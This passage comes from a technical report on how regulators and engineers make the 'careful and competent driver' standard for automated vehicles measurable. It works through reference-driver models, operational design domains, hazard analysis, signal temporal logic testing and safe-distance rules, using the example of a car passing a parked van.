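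Members of the public also disagreed about what "careful and competent" means. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. In Stirling, some non-drivers took the phrase to mean the top 5% of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers qualified. A driver there complained of "15 different opinions about what it means".

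The share of participants who called the benchmark reasonable rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Part of that rise probably reflects how the organisers explained the benchmark. They showed a graph that placed the careful and competent driver above the average driver, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. But the department's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes the phrase as the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely, which makes it a minimum for every licensed driver. Both descriptions can be true if ordinary drivers often fall below the legal minimum, but an engineer still has to know whether to model an ordinary driver on a good day or an expert.

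In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents said they would use a self-driving car that was exactly as safe as a competent and careful driver, and about three in four said they would use one that was much safer.

Workshop participants described good driving mostly in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions, and seldom in terms of casualty figures. The department took the same approach and drafted ten principles, most of which follow from five themes it found in the evidence. The last column of this table lists some of what a tester would still need to know about the parked van.

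| Theme | Draft principles | Still undefined for the parked van |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeying traffic rules | 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | which of the Code's advice is binding |
| Vehicle control | 2. Keep control at all times | how hard the car may brake or swerve |
| Hazard anticipation, perception and reaction | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | the highest speed past a hidden area |
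| Adaptability to road conditions | 4. Adapt to road and weather | how much slower to go in the wet |
| Interaction with other road users | 5. Behave predictably; 7. Interact safely with everyone, especially those most at risk; 8. Interact safely with emergency services | how wide a gap to leave |
| Safety for all groups | 6. Improve road safety for all | what increase in pedestrian risk is "disproportionate" |
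| Specific to automation | 9. Drive autonomously only within design limits; 10. Suit the territory | how poor visibility must be before the car stops driving itself |

Principles 6 and 10 address two problems that average crash rates don't show. Principle 6 rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, which limits but doesn't forbid the risk transfer that Koopman and Widen object to. Principle 10 requires comparisons to be with sober, attentive and law-abiding human drivers in similar places and circumstances.

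None of the principles sets a numerical safety target. Some people had suggested one, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance matching the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport refused for three reasons. First, British pilot schemes will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Second, a fair benchmark is hard to set, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Third, a minister has to decide on authorisation before crash statistics are available.

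These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of first approval, but weaker reasons to have no number after that. The department must assess the fleet every year, and it can hardly tell whether roads have become safer without counting something. These reasons also do not rule out numbers that describe behaviour, such as a reaction time or a passing speed, which a laboratory can measure before the car carries passengers.

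Industry bodies disagree about how much the government should specify. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft but argues that it needs clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. techUK argues that no single metric will work for all vehicles in all operating conditions, and prefers to let manufacturers define the standard for each deployment and show that they meet it. These positions are compatible if the metrics vary with the operational design domain.

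The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027. The government does not appear to have published its response by early December. MPs debated the subject on 25 November, and the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that monitoring would continue once vehicles were on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who maintain, repair and recalibrate the vehicles (Salisbury, 2026). The complaint is fair, because a badly recalibrated sensor could make a car drive worse than the one that passed the test.

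### Modelling the reference driver

One way to make "careful and competent" measurable is to model such a driver as a set of equations, put the model and the ADS in the same simulated situation, and compare the results. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping does this for a few motorway situations. It applies to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version, as MarkLines reproduces it, limited the system to 60 km/h.

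The 2021 text, available through Lexploria, sets specific rules for some events and requires the system to minimise risk in all others at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex offers two driver models as guidance. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the models separate preventable situations, where the system must avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones.

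In a cut-in, a slower car in the next lane moves into the path of the automated car. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how the first model, known as the competent and careful driver model, responds:

1. It ignores the other car as long as that car stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its own lane, which counts as normal wandering.
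2. Once the other car leaves this zone, the model takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 s to start braking, so the total reaction time is 1.15 s.
4. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 s.
5. Its braking builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s² and stays there. It never steers.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other at a steady 64 km/h, so that the gap closes at 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. The model avoids a collision if it can remove this difference in speed before the gap runs out. The distance it needs has three parts:

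- during the reaction time: 10 × 1.15 = 11.5 m
- while the braking builds up: 10 × 0.6 − (7.6 × 0.6²)/6 = 5.54 m, after which the closing speed is 7.72 m/s
- under full braking: 7.72²/(2 × 7.6) = 3.92 m

The total is about 21 m. If the other car leaves its wandering zone with a gap of more than 21 m, the collision is preventable, and an ADS that crashes has done worse than the reference driver. With a smaller gap, the model would have crashed too. Changing the reaction time moves this line:

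| Total reaction time | Closing at 18 km/h | Closing at 36 km/h | Closing at 72 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 s | 6.8 m | 17.0 m | 47.2 m |
| 1.15 s (Regulation 157) | 8.8 m | 21.0 m | 55.2 m |
| 1.5 s | 10.5 m | 24.5 m | 62.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 13.0 m | 29.5 m | 72.2 m |

At a closing speed of 36 km/h, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds a metre to the gap needed to avoid a crash. A crash that began with a gap of 19 m is unpreventable under the regulation's figures, but preventable for a driver who reacts in 0.75 s. An automated car that reacted in 0.3 s and braked equally hard would need only 12.5 m. For gaps between 12.5 and 21 m, the human benchmark therefore classes as unpreventable some crashes that the automated car could have avoided. A participant in the Norfolk workshops raised much the same objection, saying that the benchmark should not depend on what humans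 do.

The definition of when a cut-in starts matters as much as the reaction time. A car 1.9 m wide, drifting sideways at 1 m/s in a lane 3.5 m wide, leaves the wandering zone about 0.4 s before its side reaches the lane marking. A model that timed the reaction from the lane marking would therefore need about 4 m more distance at the same closing speed, even with the same reaction time.

The 2-second rule makes this driver less careful than its name suggests, because the model doesn't brake until the time to collision falls to 2 s. With an initial gap of 40 m, the model has finished reacting when the gap is 28.5 m, but the time to collision is still 2.85 s. It therefore continues at full speed until the gap is 20 m, then brakes hard. It avoids the crash with about 10 m to spare, though most passengers would probably prefer a driver who slowed down earlier.

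The regulation's second model, the fuzzy safety model, does start slowing earlier. It checks whether the other car is moving into its path and whether the gap is becoming unsafe, then computes two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how far the situation has departed from defensive driving, and the second measures how close a crash is. While the second score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 produces 2 m/s². Once the second score is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². The model is called "fuzzy" because its response is graded rather than triggered by a single threshold.

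Olleja and colleagues compared both models with real drivers. They selected 38 cut-ins from an American study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each cut-in, the driver had narrowly avoided a crash by braking. In simulation, they removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and let each model take over. The first model generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

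The sample favours the humans somewhat because it includes only drivers who avoided a crash, and those who reacted too slowly would be in the crash records instead. The researchers also left out distracted drivers and those who steered away. Even so, a model of a competent and careful driver ought to avoid crashes that ordinary volunteers avoided. A benchmark that reacts too slowly lets developers justify crashes that people prevent, while one that reacts too readily encourages them to build cars that brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts, which is uncomfortable and may get them hit from behind. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement and should be validated for each type of situation they cover.

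Waymo has its own reference driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its reaction time varies with how quickly evidence of a conflict builds up. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, by Engström and colleagues, measures that time from the moment events begin to contradict what a driver would expect. This starting point suits city streets better than a fixed distance from the centre of a lane, though somebody has to judge what a driver would have expected.

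*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes how Waymo compares its system with a model of an always-attentive human driver. The tests cover conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. Engineers collect scenarios from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge of the area of operation, then run them in simulation and compare the system with the reference driver on collisions and serious injuries. In a related study of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's researchers found that the reference driver would have prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The figures for Waymo's system were 75% and 93%. The number of crashes was small, and Waymo designed both the benchmark and the system it tested, but an always-attentive driver is a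 much harder standard to meet than an average one.

The Department for Transport cites an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo, and concludes only that current deployments seem to do better than an average driver. That would satisfy the third of the Law Commissions' standards, but it does not establish that the vehicles meet the first, which is to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

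Reference-driver tests do not assess how a driver behaves before a conflict begins. In the simulations by Olleja and colleagues, each model took over a car already travelling at the original driver's speed. Such a test measures how competently the model reacts, but a careful driver may have slowed down beforehand. Waymo's comparison of its car with an attentive human in the Santa Monica crash favours the car's reactions. However, if the imagined human also started at 17 mph, the comparison cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past a queue of stopped vehicles near a school.

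### Assessing behaviour as a driving examiner would

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, and Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves vehicles, have together written a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. They adapted it from the framework that driving examiners use for human candidates. According to the Department for Transport, the agencies will use it first for vehicles in commercial pilots, and it should later support full authorisation.

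The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar assessment for automated lane keeping, with categories drawn from several human driving standards. It defines the reference driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the examiner training programme of the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. "Careful" and "competent" are open to interpretation, whereas this is a qualification that a person either has or lacks. It is also well above the level of a newly licensed driver. Workshop participants in Britain had similar ideas. One suggested the advanced driving test, and another, a driving instructor for 22 years, suggested an experienced instructor.

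For the parked van, a behavioural criterion might require the car to drive slowly enough to stop if a person stepped out 15 m ahead. For the car in the stopping-distance example, that means about 24 mph or less. A tester can check this every time the car passes a parked van, even if nobody steps out, whereas a reference-driver test requires a conflict. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence recommended a "speed, space, surprise, consequence model" for similar reasons. According to the Department for Transport's summary, the model offers measurable criteria for such things as how a car adjusts its speed and whether its decisions take account of the consequences.

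One main weakness of the behavioural approach is that people disagree about what good behaviour is. In the workshops, some rural non-drivers wanted automated cars to follow the Highway Code exactly, while rural drivers wanted them to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it. The drivers also worried that excessive caution would frustrate other motorists.

A more serious problem is that good behaviour on one drive is much weaker evidence about a machine than about a human. An examiner can pass a human after a short drive because the candidate has ordinary human abilities. Someone who sees one pedestrian and slows down will almost certainly recognise the next, even if that one is carrying an umbrella, but a learned detector may not. The department nevertheless expects that if individual vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers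 and the roads will become safer. This prediction may well be true, but only crash data from the road can confirm it.

The UN guidance on the new regulation for automated driving systems allows both approaches. Britain proposed wording to this effect on 31 May 2026. The later UNECE draft describes the competent and careful driver as a "technology-neutral comparator". It does not presume that any single approach is better, and gives reference drivers and behavioural assessment as examples. Manufacturers may combine them, but must account for national differences and should take care in selecting, processing and interpreting any data on human drivers.

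This flexibility is reasonable, given that the two models in Regulation 157 give different results and neither covers a pedestrian behind a van. But it also means that an approval authority could in effect set two safety levels under the same legal standard, by accepting one manufacturer's hypothetical driver who reacts in 0.75 s and another's who reacts in 1.5 s. In the cut-in at a closing speed of 36 km/h, the first manufacturer's vehicle would have to avoid every crash that began with a gap of more than 17 m, and the second's only those that began with a gap of more than 24.5 m.

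## Defining where the car may drive, what it must do there and what could go wrong

The fastest a careful driver would pass a parked van depends on whether the road is wet, how bright the street is and who else is around. Before engineers can set that speed for an automated car, they have to write down the conditions in which it will drive, what it must be able to do in them, and how it could cause harm.

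### Writing an operational design domain

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), is the international standard for describing an ODD. It sorts driving conditions under three headings. Scenery covers fixed features such as lanes, junctions and street lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light, fog and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car's own speed. An earlier British specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), used the same headings. It counts parked vehicles as traffic, so the stationary van is a dynamic element.

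Each attribute needs a measurable boundary. For rain, Khastgir requires a rate in millimetres per hour and the period and area over which it was measured. Light rain is below 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain goes up to 7.6, heavy rain up to 50 and violent rain up to 100. The period and area matter because rain varies over seconds and tens of metres. A car at 30 mph covers 800 m in a minute, so it can drive through a downpour that barely affects a one-minute average at the nearest gauge.

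The suggested classes don't always match everyday usage. "Night" means less than 1 lux and "day" more than 2,000, so a city street under street lights usually falls in between. Two laboratories using "night" in its everyday sense could both report a night test even if one tested in near-total darkness and the other under bright lamps.

For the street with the van, part of an ODD might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

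| Attribute | Vague version | Measurable version | How the car could check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | quiet streets | speed limit of 30 mph or less, lanes at least 2.8 m wide | map, cameras |
| Rain | no heavy rain | up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute within 1 km | rain sensor, weather service |
| Light | good visibility | at least 5 lux at the road surface | light sensor, map of street lights |
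| Other road users | normal traffic | pedestrians, cyclists, animals, parked vehicles | object detection |
| Own speed | a suitable speed | up to 30 mph when dry, 20 mph in rain | wheel sensors |

The speed limit in the last row depends on the rain. Khastgir gives a similar example, with a maximum of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain, and warns that a checklist may fail to capture such dependencies. Computer code can capture them. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses the ISO categories in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. Its template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 m and returns an error for any other value. Test tools can also read the file, which they can't easily do with an ODD written in prose.

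The draft UN rules also require manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Noticing that conditions have changed

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the car will be used, and from the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around the car at this moment. No practical ODD covers everything that may happen where the car is used, so the ODD's boundary has to be objective and the car needs a safe response for when it crosses that boundary.

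Khastgir says the car can switch to a restricted mode, for instance by driving more slowly, or, if it is a Level 3 system, ask a human to take over. Otherwise it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with it stopped in a stable position. All of these depend on noticing the change, but ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring requirements. BSI's *Operational design domain*, the British guide that replaced Khastgir's specification in 2025, does cover support for monitoring.

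An ODD limit is of little use unless the car, or someone in contact with it, can tell when it is breached. For example, the car cannot check a limit such as "no pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles", because it cannot see whether anyone is there. It can check "no parked vehicles within two metres of the car's path", but that limit would rule out most city streets.

Faults can also limit the conditions a car can handle. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, recommends a minimum equipment list for each driving mode, made up of the subsystems that must be free of faults. A car with a failed corner radar might then be allowed to continue only in daylight and at 20 mph.

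### From driving conditions to competencies

An ODD doesn't specify what the car has to do in those conditions. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, try to fill this gap. The three work for the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, and they describe driving at three levels:

- A manoeuvre is a physical action without a goal, such as braking.
- A behaviour is an action with a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle.
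- A behavioural competency is a behaviour together with ODD conditions and criteria for success, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of 2 s.

A tester can pass or fail a car only on a competency, because the other descriptions lack conditions or criteria. This definition of a competency comes from a best practice published by AVSC, an industry consortium.

Shinde and colleagues list 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for city streets and five for freight depots. For each, their template asks what triggers the behaviour, when it starts and ends, what the car must detect, which metrics apply, and how the ODD changes the thresholds. A behaviour combined with particular ODD values gives a family of test scenarios:

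S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

Here b is the behaviour, ω is a choice of road, traffic, weather and so on, and ⊗ means "carried out under". In the worked example, b is a lane change and ω is a three-lane highway on a rainy night, with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and another vehicle cutting in with a time to collision of 1.5 s. The minimum acceptable time to collision rises by 20% because of the rain and darkness. The 20% is purely illustrative, and the formula doesn't help to find the right figure.

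None of the eight city behaviours is passing a parked vehicle. The nearest is avoiding pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, which they class as mainly a matter of steering, whereas a hidden pedestrian mostly calls for a lower speed. They do say that the list is incomplete. But a developer who treated it as complete might never test the van. Under their template, the missing competency could read:

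| Field | Passing a parked vehicle |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | a stationary vehicle hides part of the roadside |
| Start and end | starts when the hidden area is 40 m ahead; ends when the sensors can see into it |
| Must detect | the vehicle, the edge of the hidden area, feet visible under the vehicle, anyone who emerges |
| Metrics | speed at each distance from the hidden area, sideways gap, any contact |
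| Effect of the ODD | lower speed on wet roads, in poor light and near schools |

### Hazards from faults

Engineers then ask how the car could cause harm while passing the van. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults. In its hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers combine each possible malfunction with a driving situation, then rate how severe the injuries would be (S0 to S3), how much the car is exposed to the situation (E0 to E4), and how well the people involved could still prevent the harm (C0 to C3, with C3 being the hardest to prevent). The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, or none if the risk is low enough.

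If a fault disabled the brakes as the car passed the van at 30 mph, a pedestrian could die (S3). A city car passes parked vehicles for much of its working life (E4), and this one has no driver to step in (C3). Together, these ratings give level D, the strictest, with a safety goal such as "the car shall not lose the ability to brake". Level D requires the most rigorous development methods and a rate of dangerous random hardware failures below one per 100 million hours.

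The level depends on how finely the engineer describes the situation. "Passing a van while a pedestrian steps out" may take up less than 1% of driving time, which lowers exposure to E2 and the level to B. Adding "in heavy rain" might lower exposure to E1 and the level to A, though the brakes and the pedestrian are the same. The standard forbids describing situations in so much detail that the level is inappropriately lowered, but it leaves engineers to judge what is inappropriate.

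### Hazards without any fault

ISO 21448 attributes hazards that arise without a fault, such as the hidden pedestrian, to a functional insufficiency that a triggering condition exposes. In that example, the insufficiency might be a planner that treats road hidden from the sensors as empty, and the triggering condition would be a person behind the van. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) puts these hazards under "operational safety", along with missed detections, fog, low sun and foreseeable misuse.

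Under ISO 21448, engineers specify the function and its ODD, identify hazards, and trace them to insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They then improve the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, for which the van provides examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | the van stands on an open road with a clear view all round it | a pedestrian steps out from behind the van |
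| Unknown | the van has an odd paint scheme that nobody considered, and the detector copes | the van has a mirror finish that nobody considered, and the detector takes the reflection for empty road |

The aim is to make both hazardous areas small. Engineers can test known hazards directly, but they have to search for unknown ones, for example by varying simulations at random or driving long distances. It also helps to use scenarios that the developers did not think up, such as those taken from crash records. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2023), from the French transport ministry, calls such scenarios "exogenous" because they come from outside the analysis of the system.

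### System-theoretic process analysis

Researchers have tried several methods for finding insufficiencies. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) mentions fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). STPA treats accidents as failures of control. As *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains, it assumes that components can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed. Applied to the van, its four steps are:

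1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is a car going too fast to avoid somebody who emerges.
2. Draw the control structure. The planner orders changes of speed, the brakes and motor carry them out, and the perception software reports the results. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that controllers may also be people or teams, so the staff who assist the car remotely belong in the diagram.
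3. Look for unsafe control actions by checking each order against four ways it could cause a hazard.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which are the possible causes of each unsafe action.

For the order "slow down", the third step gives the following:

| How the order can be unsafe | Example at the van |
| --- | --- |
| The planner doesn't give it | the car passes at 30 mph |
| The planner gives it and so creates a hazard | the car brakes hard with a cyclist close behind |
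| The planner gives it too early, too late or out of order | the car slows only once the pedestrian is in view |
| The planner ends it too soon or continues it too long | the car speeds up before its sensors can see past the van |

The car might pass at 30 mph because the planner aims for the speed limit, or because a map wrongly shows the street as free of parking. Another possible cause is that the perception software reports "nothing detected" both for empty road and for road it cannot see. Each component would then meet its own specification, because the perception software detected nothing and the planner drove where nothing was reported.

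STPA is harder to apply in such detail to an end-to-end system, because the system may not pass such a report from perception to planning. Earlier studies had mostly examined single modules of conventional systems, so *UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a version of STPA for end-to-end systems.

### Writing the safety requirement

Reversing the unsafe action "the planner does not slow down for a van that hides the roadside" gives the requirement "the planner shall slow down", but that requirement needs a threshold. Stopping distance alone won't provide one, because the permitted speed would fall to zero as the car drew level with the end of the van.

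The sideways gap between the car and the van provides a more workable threshold. A person who steps out at speed w needs c/w seconds to cross a gap of width c. If the car is far enough away, it can stop. If it is too close to stop, it has to get past before the person reaches its path. The worst case is a person who appears just inside the stopping distance, so the car must be able to cover that distance at constant speed within c/w seconds. For a response time t and braking a:

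v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·c/w, and therefore v ≤ 2a(c/w − t)

The table uses a response time of 0.5 s, braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, a walking speed of 1.5 m/s and a running speed of 3 m/s.

| Gap to the van | Dry road, person walking | Wet road, person walking | Dry road, person running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m | 4 mph | 3 mph | no safe speed |
| 1.5 m | 13 mph | 9 mph | no safe speed |
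| 2.0 m | 22 mph | 15 mph | 4 mph |
| 2.5 m | 31 mph | 21 mph | 9 mph |

A requirement to leave one metre beside a parked vehicle would therefore be inadequate unless the car also drove at walking pace. Moving over by another metre helps far more than any plausible improvement in the brakes. The calculation is simplified. It ignores people who walk into the side of the car, and a real car that was too close to stop would probably brake anyway and might hit the person at low speed.

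The written requirement might then limit the car's speed (quantity) to 2a(c/w − t) (threshold) on streets within the ODD while a parked vehicle up to 40 m ahead hides an area large enough for a person (condition). Here w = 1.5 m/s, t = 0.5 s and a is set for the current road surface. The car would have to stay within the limit in every one of 1,000 recorded passes (method). The choice of w is partly a decision about acceptable risk, because a car that complies could still hit a running child. The developer has to count such injuries against the limit per encounter. Near a school, 3 m/s would be a sensible value for w.

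### How these definitions go wrong

An operational design domain (ODD) can be too coarse to test. If it specifies "urban roads in good weather", testers can't tell whether a run in drizzle counts, or what share of the permitted conditions they have covered. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) makes the same point about fuzzy boundaries for farm machinery. A coarse ODD also commits the developer to more than it seems to, because under Khastgir's specification a developer who names only a broad category must comply with everything in it.

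Even a detailed ODD may omit how people behave. UN negotiators have discussed whether a car may move to a new area without a change to its ODD. One proposal, listed by the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, might allow this if the area fits the existing ODD, but would require an amended safety case if traffic laws or behaviour differ. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed mentioning traffic behaviour explicitly because the ODD does not define it. Two cities may have identical streets and weather, but if people in one step out from behind parked vehicles ten times as often, the permitted chance of injury per encounter there is ten times lower.

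A developer can also narrow the ODD to suit the test results. If the car fails in moderate rain, lowering the rain limit to 2.5 mm/h means those failures no longer count. This is legitimate if the car stops driving when the rain gets heavier. A regulator could check this by comparing weather records with the fleet's logs. If rain exceeds the limit for 3% of planned service hours, the cars should be off the road or in a restricted mode for about 3% of those hours. Frequent exits from the ODD also add risk, because a robotaxi that pulls over in the rain becomes another parked vehicle that pedestrians may step out from behind.

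Interactions between conditions are harder to handle because the number of combinations grows multiplicatively. Six attributes with four values each give 4,096 combinations, and pairing each combination with 21 behaviours gives 86,016 scenario families. Shinde and colleagues know of no public metric for how much of such a scenario space a set of tests covers.

Test data may also fail to reveal how conditions interact. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) describes 1,231 images of a dummy pedestrian and a red car, taken from 4 to 250 m away on a test road in Virginia in clear daylight, in rainy daylight, and on rainy nights with and without street lights. There are no images from a clear night, so the data cannot show whether rain impairs perception more at night than by day. The artificial rain fell at 64 mm/h, which is "violent" on Khastgir's scale, so the images may not represent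 ordinary rain well. Other test sites produce between 30 and about 104 mm/h, according to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which examines how these nominal rates relate to real rainfall.

Some hazards will be missing from every list. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive ODD, which includes only the conditions it names, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not exclude. If soap foam from a street party drifts across the road, a car with a restrictive ODD should stop driving, while one with a permissive ODD is supposed to handle it. The restrictive form seems safer, but only if the car can recognise the foam as unfamiliar.

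Analysts have a similar problem because STPA, though systematic, covers only the control structure that somebody has drawn. The specification that Nolte and colleagues examined had no category for hidden areas, so an analyst who relied on it could have checked every control action and still missed the pedestrian behind the van. Some hazards of this kind will become apparent only when the cars are in service.

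## Writing driving rules a computer can check, and ranking safety against speed

The speed requirement for passing the van mixes a formula with ordinary English, so two engineers could still program it differently. One might check the car's speed only as it draws level with the van, while the other checks it at every instant once the car is within 40 m of the van. A formal language removes this kind of ambiguity and lets a computer apply the same rule to thousands of recorded or simulated drives.

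### Signal temporal logic

Many researchers use signal temporal logic (STL) for this. It treats a drive as a set of signals, meaning quantities that change over time, such as the car's speed or its distance from a pedestrian. A basic statement compares a signal with a number, as in "distance ≥ 1 m", and is true or false at each instant. "Always" requires the statement to hold at every instant, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once. Either operator can have a time bound. For example, a rule against dithering might read:

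always (if the road ahead is clear, then eventually within 3 s the speed is above 1 m/s)

This rule is precise but wrong. If a pedestrian steps out one second after the road was clear, the rule still requires the car to move off within the next two seconds. Ending the rule with "the speed is above 1 m/s or the road is no longer clear" fixes this. Formal rules often need such exceptions, and a computer will enforce a rule even if one is missing.

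A pass or a fail doesn't show how close the result was, so engineers also compute a robustness value. It is positive if the drive satisfied the rule and negative if the drive broke it, and its size is the margin. For "always at least 1 m from a pedestrian", the value is the closest approach minus 1 m. A drive that came no closer than 1.4 m scores +0.4, and one that came within 0.7 m scores −0.3. Longer rules follow a simple arithmetic:

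| Operator | Robustness value |
| --- | --- |
| always | the smallest margin at any instant |
| eventually | the largest margin at any instant |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |

Suppose the rule also requires the car to get back to 8 m/s within 5 s, and the car that kept 1.4 m away reaches 8.2 m/s. The two margins are +0.4 m and +0.2 m/s, and the whole rule takes the smaller number, +0.2, as its score. But this compares metres with metres per second. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each margin by a typical size for that quantity. This makes the numbers comparable, but somebody has to choose the typical sizes.

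For an "always" rule, the value also reflects only the worst instant. A car that passes one pedestrian at 0.7 m scores the same as a car that passes twenty at that distance. Another limitation arose in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 formal driving rules. It measures how far a car has strayed off the road using the area of the car outside the road. That area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so the benchmark adds a term for distance.

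### Searching for drives that break a rule

Because the robustness value falls as a drive gets closer to breaking a rule, a program can use it to search for failures, which engineers call falsification. The program simulates a drive, computes the value, changes something such as the pedestrian's speed, and tries again, favouring changes that lower the value. Once the value drops below zero, the program has found a failing test.

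In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) tried it on a scene much like the one with the van. A simulated car approached a row of parked cars at 10 to 30 m/s while a pedestrian crossed in front of one of them at 1.5 to 6 m/s. They also varied the model and colour of the parked car and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes, because these can confuse a camera-based detector. They first ran 195 tests covering many combinations of these values. Then, for each rule, they ran a search of up to 300 more simulations, starting from the passing tests with the lowest robustness values.

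| Rule | Failures in the first 195 tests | Further failures from the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car does not collide with anything | 67 | 5 |
| The camera detects a visible object within a set time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision follows shortly after a sensing error | 67 | 12 |

The search found only five more collisions, but a third of the first tests had already failed. It should be more useful where failures are rare. In a harder scene, where the car turned left and an oncoming car ran a red light, the search needed 58 simulations to find a collision that followed a sensing error.

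A failing test is not always the car's fault. The pedestrian was directly in front of the car when it was 1.4 s away, or 42 m at 30 m/s. With the response time and braking assumed earlier for the van, a car at that speed needs 90 m to stop. Tuncali and colleagues warn that if the only rule is "do not collide", a powerful search will steer other road users into the car until no driver could avoid a collision. Their rule about sensing errors is a partial remedy. A test can break that rule only if there is a collision, so the equal counts of 67 collisions and 67 violations mean that every collision in the first batch followed a sensing error. At the highest speeds, though, a perfect detector might not have helped.

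Zeng and colleagues at Huawei try to generate dangerous situations, but only ones the car can survive. In their version of STL, every clause names the road user whose movements it may change. The program first works out an attack, such as another car cutting in, assuming the tested car carries on as before. It then keeps the attack fixed and works out how the tested car could respond. A program that adjusts both at once can satisfy the clauses protecting the tested car by moving the attacker out of the way, which removes the attack. A language model drafts the formal specification from a description in words, and a checker sends errors back for repair. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. Driving software that had learned from data failed more often in the generated scenarios than in the ones they were based on.

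### Deriving a safe distance

STL can express any threshold but doesn't help choose one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) derives thresholds from physics and from assumptions about how badly other road users may behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as less about how to drive than about breaking safety down into checkable conditions.

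Its simplest rule is to avoid hitting the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and, in the worst case, spends that time accelerating at 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops.

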